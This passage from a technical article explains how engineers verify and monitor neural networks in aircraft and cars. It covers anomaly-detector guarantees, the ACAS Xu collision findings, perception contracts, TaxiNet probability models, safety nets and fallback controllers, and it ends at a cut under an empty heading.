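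A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a camera. At ten frames a second, an hour of normal data contains 36,000 frames and would produce 1,800 false alarms on average. Reducing that average to one an hour requires a p-value threshold of 1/36,000. With n calibration images, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so this threshold requires at least 35,999 images.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 99 images, the false-alarm rate for a particular set will usually be between 1.7% and 10%, or about 600 to 3,600 false alarms an hour. A larger calibration set narrows this range.

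The same reasoning gives box monitors a statistical guarantee. If engineers build the box from n fresh familiar images, the probability that the next familiar image sets a new maximum for a given neuron is at most 1/(n + 1), and so is the probability that it sets a new minimum. With k neurons, the false-alarm rate is at most 2k/(n + 1), which is about 2% for 100 neurons and 10,000 images. The guarantee does not cover a box built from the network's training images, because training may have given them unusual internal values.

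Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a moving vehicle. If the calibration images come from summer flights, the guarantee no longer applies in winter, even if the network handles snow well. Consecutive video frames can also break the assumption because they are similar to each other.

The guarantee does not cover missed anomalies. If the score is a random number unrelated to the image, the false-alarm rate is still 5%, as guaranteed, but the monitor detects only 5% of anomalies.

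### Why misses are harder to bound

These guarantees differ in which images they cover:

| Method | Images covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Box or pattern monitor | every training image | no alarm |
| Provably robust monitor | every image within Δ of a training image | no alarm |
| Certified detector | every image within ε of a chosen foreign image | confidence below a proved limit |
| Conformal detector | a random new image exchangeable with the calibration set | false-alarm probability below the threshold |

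Engineers can obtain a guarantee about familiar images because they have samples of them. A guarantee about anomalies in general is much harder to obtain. If anomalies can have any distribution, they could all be copies of a single unfamiliar image that the monitor accepts, and the monitor would miss every one. To rule this out, the monitor would have to reject every image outside the familiar set, whose exact boundary is unknown.

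This is a worst case, and anomalies that arise naturally are not chosen to defeat a monitor. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. This explanation is plausible for obvious anomalies, but it does not support a general guarantee. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, even the best detector accepted between 1.2% and 65.0% of unfamiliar images, depending on the collection. An average miss rate therefore means little unless someone specifies how likely each kind of anomaly is.

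### Describing anomalies in advance

Some anomalies are easy to describe precisely. A frozen camera sends the same frame repeatedly, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever two consecutive frames are identical detects every such fault by definition. False alarms are very unlikely because random sensor noise makes a working camera's frames differ. Engineers can write similar rules for a completely black picture or for contrast below a set limit, but no such rule exists for "an object that should not be on a runway".

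Without a rule, developers can train the detector with auxiliary outliers, which are examples of unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues report that detectors trained this way perform much better, but call it a strong assumption that such examples are available.

Engineers can also bound the miss rate statistically by testing the monitor on examples kept out of training. If it detects all of 1,000 independent pictures of fuel trucks, its true miss rate on pictures from the same source is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The bound does not cover other objects, such as bicycles. Training on outliers also helped only with objects similar to those outliers in Li and colleagues' experiment.

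The collection of examples can grow during operation. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Lukina and colleagues that passes unfamiliar images to people for labelling, then updates both the network and itself. A new kind of object can then become a known class, but only if the monitor flags it. If the network's weights change, its internal values change too, so engineers have to rebuild the boxes and repeat any proofs or calibration.

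### Combining evidence over time

A vehicle's monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several consecutive suspicious frames before raising an alarm. Suppose each frame has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others. The probability of five wrong flags in a row is then 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. At ten frames a second, waiting for five flags would reduce false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about one every 90 hours, but would delay each alarm by half a second.

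The independence assumption is unrealistic. A harmless but unusual shadow may stay in view for two seconds and trigger 20 alarms in a row. If all false alarms came in such groups, the 1,800 an hour would form 90 groups, and the five-frame rule would remove none of them.

Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues developed, accumulate evidence more flexibly. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each frame it multiplies the total by

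1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the monitor's running total by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. Five frames with p-values of 0.01 would raise the total from 1 to 3,125 and trigger an alarm. To keep the p-values valid from frame to frame, the monitor has to add each new score to the calibration set. If the data are exchangeable, the total does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the vehicle runs.

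On normal data, however, the total usually shrinks. After 100 ordinary frames it is typically about 4 billionths, and it would then take 17 anomalous frames to trigger the alarm. Engineers can reset the total to 1 every ten seconds to keep the monitor responsive. Each reset adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, for a total of at most 0.36 expected false alarms an hour, far below 1,800.

This limit still assumes exchangeability, which similar consecutive frames can violate. Using only frames several seconds apart would make the assumption more reasonable but delay the alarm. More frames also do not help if the score cannot distinguish the anomaly from familiar images, as when the fuel truck produces the same internal values as a sunny runway in every frame.

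## From a property of the network to the safety of the vehicle

Most proofs and monitors cover one image at a time, but the safety of the vehicle depends on how errors add up in the closed loop. For example, the Cessna's steering rule is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. Suppose the network gets every position right but adds 5 degrees to every heading. The aircraft stops drifting sideways only when it points straight along the runway (θ = 0) and the controller holds the wheel straight (φ = 0). With the extra 5 degrees, this happens where 0.74p + 0.44 × 5 = 0, about 3 m to one side of the centerline. The aircraft would therefore exceed Boeing's limit of 1.5 m even if a verifier had proved that the heading error never exceeds 5 degrees.

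Now suppose the network halves every distance. When the aircraft is 6 m from the line, the estimate is wrong by 3 m, which violates any property that limits the error to 1 m. But if the aircraft starts parallel to the line, it still steers back, only more gently, so it is safe even though the property is false.

Aviation standards normally avoid this mismatch by refining the requirements of the whole system into a complete specification for each part. The process typically starts from the requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) argue that this process fails for neural networks because the specification of a trained network usually consists of example data, which covers only isolated points. They propose verifying the network, the controller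 and the vehicle's motion together, which is called closed-loop verification.

### Collisions despite verified properties

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how much difference the closed loop can make. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took the prototype networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved properties such as φ₃. They wanted to know whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can still come within 500 feet (152 m) of an intruder at the same altitude. Their assumptions all favour the system:

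- The sensors make no errors.
- The aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

Sensor noise or a slow pilot therefore cannot explain a collision. Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small pieces, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds and the last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
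2. For each piece, compute where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network really gives the advisory in question.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, which is beyond the system's range. The second outcome gives a complete path from an ordinary start to a near-collision.

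Because of the rounding, such a path belongs to a slightly different system. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the start of each path on the original networks and refined the grid if the aircraft missed each other. They didn't have to refine it at first, because within a minute the search found encounters in which the original networks also allowed a near-collision.

In one of these cases, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third case, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder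 jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input is the cause.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only aircraft flying at 305 to 366 metres per second. They proved in 32 minutes that the system is safe at these speeds if it includes the rounding step. At 294 metres per second, the original networks failed again.

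Random testing would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at constant altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. When they also varied the time until the aircraft reached the same altitude, they found an average of 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none. In that second group, the fastest aircraft to fail flew at 105 metres per second, far below the 294 that the backward search found.

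These results show that proving several properties of a network doesn't guarantee the aircraft's safety, because networks with such proofs still steered an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions. However, the results concern an early prototype and don't show how often such collisions would occur in real traffic, where speeds and angles are not uniformly random.

### A closed-loop proof that succeeded

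Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved two similar systems safe in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They built both systems themselves, modeling them on early versions of ACAS X. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn.

The search moved forwards from cell to cell, much as in the taxiing proof on generated images, but here the verifier found every advisory the networks could give in each cell. The search ended when the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no near-collision, none can happen later. The proof for the turning system used 74.1 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time, and it guarantees that the aircraft stay at least 319 m apart.

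However, the guarantee assumes that the aircraft fly at 61 and 56 metres per second and turn at exactly the expected rates. When the turn rates were allowed to differ slightly, a near-collision became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to give more warnings, after which the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. It failed when they allowed position errors of 5%, because the networks might then alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" until the aircraft met. It also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

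The climbing system had a similar problem with slow pilots. If a pilot took up to three seconds to respond, the system could keep reversing its advice. A simple rule that forbids a second reversal restored the proof, so engineers could fix the whole system without changing the network.

The two papers are compatible, since Bak and Tran also proved their rounded system safe at Julian and Kochenderfer's fixed speeds, in about a minute. The forward search overestimates what the aircraft can reach, so a failed proof may be a false alarm. When the backward search finds a failure, by contrast, it produces an encounter that engineers can replay.

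Both methods check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier reachability method for checking only at separate instants, and this objection matters at high speed. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 366 metres per second each get 732 m closer every second, so they could cross the 305 m danger zone between two checks. The collisions that Bak and Tran found are still valid, but their proof for fast aircraft needs to be extended to cover the time between checks. The proof for the slower turning system also holds between checks, because its aircraft can approach at no more than 117 metres per second, so a distance of 319 m at every check cannot shrink below about 260 m in between.

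### Perception contracts

Neither search works directly for a taxiing network, because nobody can list the pictures that belong to each position. Perception contracts get around this by leaving the pictures out of the safety proof. As Mitra and colleagues explain, a contract is a relation M(s, s_est) between the true state s and the network's estimate s_est. A simple contract for taxiing could be

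|s − s_est| ≤ 1 m

The safety argument then has two premises:

1. Whatever the true state is, the network's estimate satisfies M.
2. As long as every estimate satisfies M, the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

This is an assume-guarantee argument, in which engineers prove one part of a system safe on a stated assumption about another part. The second premise involves no images and no network, so engineers can prove it with established methods for control systems. They can let M vary with the state, for example by allowing large errors near the centre line and only small ones near the edge. Some methods search for a contract automatically, choosing the relation that best fits recorded data from among those that make the safety proof succeed. Researchers have used contracts for lane keeping, formation flight and automated landing. In the landing work, they narrowed a wide range of lighting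 conditions until both premises held, leaving a range of sun angles in which the system was safe.

A network verifier cannot check the first premise. It proves statements about pixels and outputs, but M also involves the true position, which is not an input to the network. Unless engineers trust a camera model or an image generator to relate the true position to the pixels, they have to test the premise on labelled images, which gives a statistical result.

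Nor can the vehicle monitor M directly, because it doesn't know its true position. If it did, it wouldn't need the estimate. One reply is to use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, the vehicle computes every true state that the contract permits:

M⁻¹(s_est) = {s : M(s, s_est)}

On a taxiway that ends 8 m from the line, an estimate of 6.5 m means the aircraft is between 5.5 and 7.5 m out, so it is still on the taxiway. At an estimate of 7.2 m, the aircraft could be 8.2 m out, so it should start a recovery manoeuvre. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used this idea for recovery during operation. It helps with errors that the contract allows for, but if fog causes an error of 4 m, the computed range no longer contains the true position, and the calculation cannot detect this.

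### TaxiNet as a chain of probabilities

A contract treats all permitted errors alike, however rare. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a table of probabilities. They sorted positions into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three (straight, left and right). Then they built a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network confused one class with another. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 67.5% as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right.

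They used these shares in a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In each step, the model draws a random estimate with probabilities that depend on the true state, the controller chooses to turn or go straight, and the aircraft moves. They used the chain to calculate how likely the aircraft is to end up more than 8 m from the line or to turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

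Their tables are enough to work out the first few moves by hand. An aircraft on the line and pointing straight has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. About 4.5 of the 61 percentage points come from cases where two mistakes cancel out. The network wrongly places the aircraft to the right of the line and also wrongly reports that it is pointing left, so the controller goes straight.

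Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard. Its rules, learned from 5,554 other images, link the network's internal values to large errors. One rule combines eight conditions on individual neurons. The network was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees on all 755 images that met them. If a new image matches a rule, the aircraft discards the image and takes another. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published probabilities.

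| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but cuts the probability of leaving the taxiway by more than half. For the aircraft to leave it in three moves, three decisions in a row must be wrong, so small improvements in accuracy compound. Almost all of the remaining risk is on the right-hand side, because the network often fails to detect that the aircraft is pointing right. But the guard also rejects correctly classified images. The network had the heading class right in 42% of the images the guard rejected.

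These percentages are not forecasts for a real aircraft, because in the model a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next position class, which is much cruder than real steering. Comparing the two columns is more informative than reading either one alone.

### How certain the probabilities are

The table entries are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities. The guarded system had narrower intervals. The basic analysis covers 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but computing the intervals took more than two hours for anything beyond four steps.

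Even for four steps, they had to leave out every confusion that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never judged an aircraft on the far left to be right of the line, an error that would make the controller steer it off the taxiway. But there were only 398 images from the far left, so the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. In the one case where the team could compute the intervals with and without the unobserved confusions, leaving them out made very little difference.

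A bigger weakness is that the model samples each error independently, although consecutive images are similar. When the aircraft is on the line, the network places it to the right in 14.8% of images. Three such errors in a row would have a probability of 0.3% if they were independent, but if one shadow caused all three, the probability could be as high as 14.8%.

The same assumption makes aborted runs look extremely rare. The modelled aircraft aborts, for instance by handing control to the pilot, after ten rejected images in a row. With a rejection rate of 17.9%, the chance of this at any one step is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. At the opposite extreme, if all ten images always had the same result, the aircraft would abort at 17.9% of steps.

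An average confusion matrix for an object detector can also hide whether an error matters. Missing a pedestrian 100 m away does little harm if the network detects the same person at 60 m. Mitra and colleagues describe a variant by Badithela and colleagues that records errors separately for each range of distances, so the analysis can distinguish distant misses from closer ones.

### Safe sequences of estimates

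All of these probabilities depend on the test images. In a follow-up, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu and the same colleagues looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on them. Their analysis removes the network and lets the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. A program then computes the weakest assumption under which the aircraft stays safe, meaning the one that forbids only those sequences of estimates that would lead to an accident.

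The resulting rules tolerate many errors. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than 11.66 degrees further right. With three classes each for position and heading, the network can give nine different estimates. Three of them are safe:

- right of the line and pointing right, which is correct
- right of the line and pointing straight
- on the line and pointing right

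The last two estimates are wrong, but the controller turns left in all three cases. The other six would take the aircraft out of its safe range. Pasareanu suggests using such rules in training, so that the network has to avoid only the errors that would take the aircraft out of that range.

It would be very hard to prove that TaxiNet always satisfies the assumption, so the aircraft checks it during operation. The program states the assumption only in terms of the network's estimates, which a monitor can read. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight, and the network wrongly places it to the left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If the next estimate is "on the line, pointing straight", the controller would hold that heading and the aircraft would leave the safe range. The monitor therefore stops the aircraft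 when it receives the second estimate, even though that estimate looks normal by itself.

This works because the model's aircraft always responds to a command in the same way. The monitor can in effect work out the commands, and then the true position, from the starting point and the sequence of estimates. The guarantee holds even in fog or on an unfamiliar runway, but it depends on the starting point and the model of the aircraft's motion being correct. A crosswind or a slippery surface could make the calculated position wrong.

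The monitor's other drawback is that it stops the aircraft whenever a forbidden sequence occurs, so a poor network will cause many stops. Pasareanu's team estimated how often the aircraft would stop with a more accurate and a less accurate network. Those estimates do depend on representative images, so a change in the weather could make the system unusable without making it unsafe, provided that stopping is a safe response.

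### Checking the model against new data

The probability tables and most contracts depend on the data used to build them. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the input distribution is fixed and that their images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Mitra and colleagues warn that such guarantees apply only within a narrow range of operating conditions, and that much of the data comes from simulators because labelled real-world images are expensive.

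The method of Peper and colleagues can test whether an old model still fits by calculating how likely a new environment's probabilities are to lie within the ranges stored for the old one. They tried this in their simulated waypoint task on four sets of runs from the original environment and ten from environments where they had shifted the position estimates. The calculated confidence was between 65% and 78% for the original environment and zero for all ten shifted ones. However, the shifts were large, and even the mildest reduced the success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they were not certain whether the old model still applied, and an operator would probably find these the hardest to judge.

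The score for the whole system is also a median over all the states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had very little data, and they consider the lowest score of any state too sensitive to such gaps. However, a median can stay high while almost half of the states have changed. If low sun blinded the camera only at one end of a runway, the score might hardly move, even though the aircraft could leave the runway there. Peper and colleagues' theorem applies to their most conservative method.

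The safety figure depends on how finely the engineers divide the space. In one test, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low figure may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

After deployment, an operator could repeat the calculation with recordings from service, if these included the true positions, for example from a precise satellite receiver that the steering does not use. Mitra and colleagues point out that developers keep retraining networks after release, and that it is still an open question how to carry a proof over from one version to the next. A retrained TaxiNet would need new probability tables, so the calculation would have to be repeated then too. Pasareanu's assumption would stay the same, because it depends only on the controller and the aircraft's motion.

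## Using a monitor to check the assumptions of a proof

A proof about a perception network always depends on an assumption, such as that the camera's picture lies in the verified set. Engineers cannot make the assumption true, but they can try to check it while the vehicle is moving. If A is the assumption, the combined safety argument is:

1. As long as A holds, the network's output is safe.
2. Whenever A fails, the monitor raises an alarm.
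3. After an alarm, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe.
4. So the vehicle is always safe.

A verifier can prove the opening statement, and the conclusion follows if the statements about the monitor and the fallback are also true. In practice, those two depend on four conditions:

- The vehicle can observe whether A holds.
- The monitor rarely misses a failure of A.
- The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.
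- The fallback works in the conditions that made A fail.

Assumptions that are easy to check are often hard to relate to the scene, and vice versa. Suppose A is that the picture differs from some stored photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel. A computer can check this exactly, so the monitor would never miss a violation of A, but it would raise an alarm on almost every frame because few future pictures will be that close to a stored one. The alarms would be far more useful if A were "there is no fog", but engineers would have to define fog in pixels for the proof, and the monitor would have to recognise it on the runway.

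A monitor can have very little time to raise an alarm. Suppose an aircraft is on the centre line, taxiing at 5 metres per second, when wrong estimates turn its nose 10 degrees to one side. It drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels another 6.25 m before it stops, 1.09 m of it sideways. At ten frames a second, an alarm after one frame leaves the aircraft 1.17 m from the line, within Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. If the monitor waits for five suspicious frames to avoid false alarms, the aircraft stops 1.52 m from the line, just over the limit.

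The fallback can fail for the same reason as the network. When the TaxiNet guard rejects an image, it takes another, which helps if one frame is bad but not if the whole taxiway is in fog. Audi's steering network is itself a continuously running backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. If snow covers the markings, both may fail together. A pilot who is handed control may have only seconds to understand what is happening. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

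### A proof over an envelope of internal values

Cheng and colleagues applied the combined argument to Audi's network. The second network, which recognises right-hand bends, takes the main network's internal values as input, so their verifier has to analyse only the last few layers. This keeps the calculation small, and the proof remains sound as long as the verifier covers every combination of internal values that a real image can produce.

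Those combinations are hard to choose. Bound propagation from the pixels gives a set that is certain to be large enough, but it can be too large for the proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore used only the range of values that occurred on the training images. Assumption A is that the values stay within this range. For example, if a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof covers only values between those limits, and a box monitor raises an alarm if a value falls outside them.

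Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, suppose two internal values, v₁ and v₂, both run from 0 to 1 in training. The main network steers by 20v₂ − 10 degrees, with positive numbers meaning right, and the second network classifies the road as a right-hand bend if v₁ is at least 0.7. The ranges alone allow v₁ to be 0.7 while v₂ is 0, which would mean steering 10 degrees left in a right-hand bend. But if the two values never differed by more than 0.2 in training, v₂ is at least 0.5 whenever the second network finds a right-hand bend, so the car never steers left. It might still steer straight on, at v₁ = 0.7 and v₂ = 0.5. Cheng and colleagues likewise ruled out steering left for Audi's network but not steering straight, although they suspect the network itself was the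 reason for the second result.

This monitor checks A exactly, so it cannot miss a value outside the envelope, and computing the differences takes a single instruction in common software. It can still accept an image that the network processes incorrectly. Suppose low sun hides the markings in a right-hand bend, and the network computes v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.1. Both values are in range and differ by only 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. The car then steers 8 degrees to the left. The proof is still correct because the second network takes the same internal values as input and does not report a right-hand bend. The earlier layers have already produced values for this bend that match a different road, and nothing later in the chain can detect the error.

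The probability γ in Cheng and colleagues' guarantee is meant to account for bends that the second network misses, but it is easy to misread because it counts them as a share of all images, not of all bends. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and γ is 1%, a guarantee that holds "with 99% probability" leaves out the one bend in five that the second network misses. Cheng and colleagues also require the main network to behave safely on every training image of a missed bend, which removes the known failures but not new ones on the road.

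### Storing the network's mistakes

Collision avoidance allows a much stronger argument, because ACAS Xu comes with a table of correct answers. Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use a neural network wherever it provably agrees with the table, and to keep the table's own entries everywhere else. They called the stored entries a safety net. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how it works:

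1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes whose edges are the values listed in the table.
2. For each box, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network can give anywhere inside it, and compare these with the table.
3. If the verifier cannot confirm that they agree, store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, first look up whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, use the stored entry. Otherwise, run the network.

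Here A is the assumption that the current input lies outside the stored boxes, which a lookup can check. The design also tolerates a weak verifier. If the verifier returns "unknown", the system stores the box as if the network were wrong there, so a failed proof uses memory but doesn't reduce safety. Damour and colleagues tried a fast bound-propagation method on every box, then used slower exact solvers on the undecided ones. They covered 304,000 boxes, all for one pair of aircraft speeds. Their two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and needed 162 kB and 39 kB of stored entries, compared with 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks themselves.

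Christensen and colleagues extended the idea to HCAS and VCAS, the turning and climbing systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had proved safe under narrow conditions. Rather than verifying boxes, they ran each network on every point in its table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. They also trained each network on all the points in its table, because it has to memorise them. Most machine-learning projects would avoid this because it encourages memorising. In the table below, a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.

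| | HCAS (turning) | VCAS (climbing) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the network gets right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals fit in the memory of a current flight computer, which has up to 512 MB. Each advisory took less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one per second.

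Christensen and colleagues report that the safety nets reduce memory by a factor of nearly 1,000 for HCAS and nearly 20 for VCAS. However, their baseline is the 4 GiB that a table for the real ACAS X would need, and HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Compared with tables for these smaller systems, the networks may not save any memory. The HCAS tables have about 2.15 million points in total and the VCAS tables about 36.5 million. Since the study keeps only the best advisory at each point, a plain list with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net for each system. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but half a byte is enough to record which of nine advisories applies, so the plain list could also shrink to about 17 MiB.

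The case for networks is better at full scale, where plain lists would be enormous, but the stored entries would also grow. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion points. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35% of them, each part would need 4.2 million stored entries. At 13 bytes per entry, the most compact format the researchers consider for HCAS, that is about 55 MB for each part and 2.2 GB for 40 parts, over four times what the flight computer has. They say their figures are not size estimates for a certified system. For example, HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 61 metres per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to about 309.

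The exhaustive check also guarantees less than Damour and colleagues' boxes, which cover the space between the table's points as well as the points themselves. The check covers only the points, so in flight the system has to round each measurement to the nearest one. The angles are nine degrees apart, and at long range the distances are 2.4 km apart. The original tables interpolate between their entries, so even a network with no errors at the table points can give different advice between them. Neither version detects a wrong measurement. Christensen and colleagues assume that every intruder broadcasts its position, and if that position is wrong, the system returns the correct advisory for the broadcast position instead of the real one.

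This design works because someone has already computed a table of the right answers for every input on the grid. No such table exists for images. Engineers could store the labelled photographs that the network gets wrong, but a new camera image would almost never match a stored one exactly. If they drew a box around each stored photograph to cover similar images, they would need to know the correct answer throughout each box and prove that the network is right everywhere outside the boxes.

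### Switching to a trusted controller

Even without a table of correct answers, a system can switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally steers the vehicle and the verified backup takes over when a monitor detects danger. The monitor has to trigger the switch while the backup can still prevent an accident.

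For a car approaching an obstacle, the switching rule can be a single formula. If the brakes always provide at least 4 metres per second squared, a car moving at v metres per second needs v²/8 metres to stop. With the obstacle at a distance d, let

B = d − v²/8

At 10 m/s and a distance of 20 m, the car can stop with B = 7.5 m to spare. Braking will work as long as B is not negative. If the monitor checks B every 0.1 seconds, the car travels about a metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch to braking while B is still at least 1 m.

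A function like B is a control barrier function if it meets three conditions:

- B is at least zero in every state in which the vehicle may start.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- The controller never lets B fall below zero.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state. For complicated vehicles, researchers train a neural network to compute B, because nobody can write it down by hand. They then have to prove that the network meets the conditions in every state, which can take a very long time.

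In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) carry out this proof while the vehicle is operating. They argue that most of the work done in advance is unnecessary because a vehicle visits only a tiny part of all possible states. At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a set time, given the limits of its thrusters or brakes. If the region includes an unsafe state, a verifier checks the conditions on the reachable part of the boundary B = 0. If the conditions fail anywhere on that part, the monitor triggers the fallback.

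Henzinger and colleagues prove that such a monitor is sound if the computed region always contains the vehicle's real path, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes before the next observation arrives. The monitor must also check far enough ahead. If the fallback needs 3 seconds and observations arrive every 0.1 seconds, for example, the monitor must check 3.2 seconds ahead, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result is ready.

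The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another. Its state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Proving the conditions for every state in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the proof was unfinished after two hours. The checks during operation took less than 16 milliseconds on average for every network, and the satellite had 100 milliseconds between control steps.

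The soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time, so a low average time isn't enough. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the calculation can take longer when the vehicle is close to the boundary, where a late alarm does the most harm. They acknowledge that the fallback may not react in time there.

A longer lookahead gives the fallback more time but interrupts more flights that might have been safe. For the largest network, which a conventional verifier had already shown to violate the conditions, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 simulated runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds and in 181 with a lookahead of 20 seconds. An alarm means that the conditions fail somewhere the satellite could go, even if the satellite would not have gone there.

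In this experiment the monitor receives the satellite's true state. A taxiing aircraft that relies on a camera has only the network's estimate of its position, so the monitor would have to start its calculation from every position that a perception contract permits. The monitor would be sound only as long as the network's errors stayed within the contract, so checking the controller during operation still requires knowing whether the perception network is right.

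### A rough failure rate

When A concerns the scene, as in "there is no fog", the monitor will sometimes miss a failure. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is abnormal, the monitor misses 10% of the abnormal frames, and the network misreads half of those it misses:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005

This is 5 frames in 100,000, or 1.8 an hour at ten frames a second. If every misread frame caused a catastrophe, the system would exceed aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour by a factor of 1.8 billion. Closing the gap with a better monitor alone would require reducing the miss rate from one in ten to one in 18 billion. Demonstrating that rate by testing, at 95% confidence, would require about 54 billion independent abnormal frames without a miss.

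The comparison is only an illustration, because most misread frames do no harm.

The calculation also assumes that frames are independent. Suppose abnormal frames come in patches of fog that last ten seconds, or 100 frames, and the monitor and the network each respond the same way to every frame in a patch. The average is still 1.8 misread frames an hour, but they come as one misread patch every 56 hours. Ten seconds of wrong steering is far more dangerous than an occasional misread frame. If even one such patch in 1,000 ended in a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still 18,000 times the target.

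The factor of one half has to be the network's error rate on the abnormal frames that the monitor misses, which can differ from its error rate on all abnormal frames. In Dario and colleagues' runway test under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of all images but on 89% of those that the scope monitor accepted. Multiplying the monitor's miss rate by 82% would therefore have underestimated the risk.

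Finally, the calculation leaves out the 999 normal frames in every 1,000, on the assumption that a proof covers them. If the network misread just one normal frame in 10,000, this would add about 3.6 errors an hour, twice as many as the monitor lets through. Better anomaly detection would not reduce these errors.

Engineers can respond by adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons, or by using the network only where its failure would not be catastrophic. Existing certification work has mostly done the latter. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that machine learning can fit into the conventional process up to assurance level C for a few applications, including a network that classifies runway signs. Level A, two steps higher, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

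### What certification asks for

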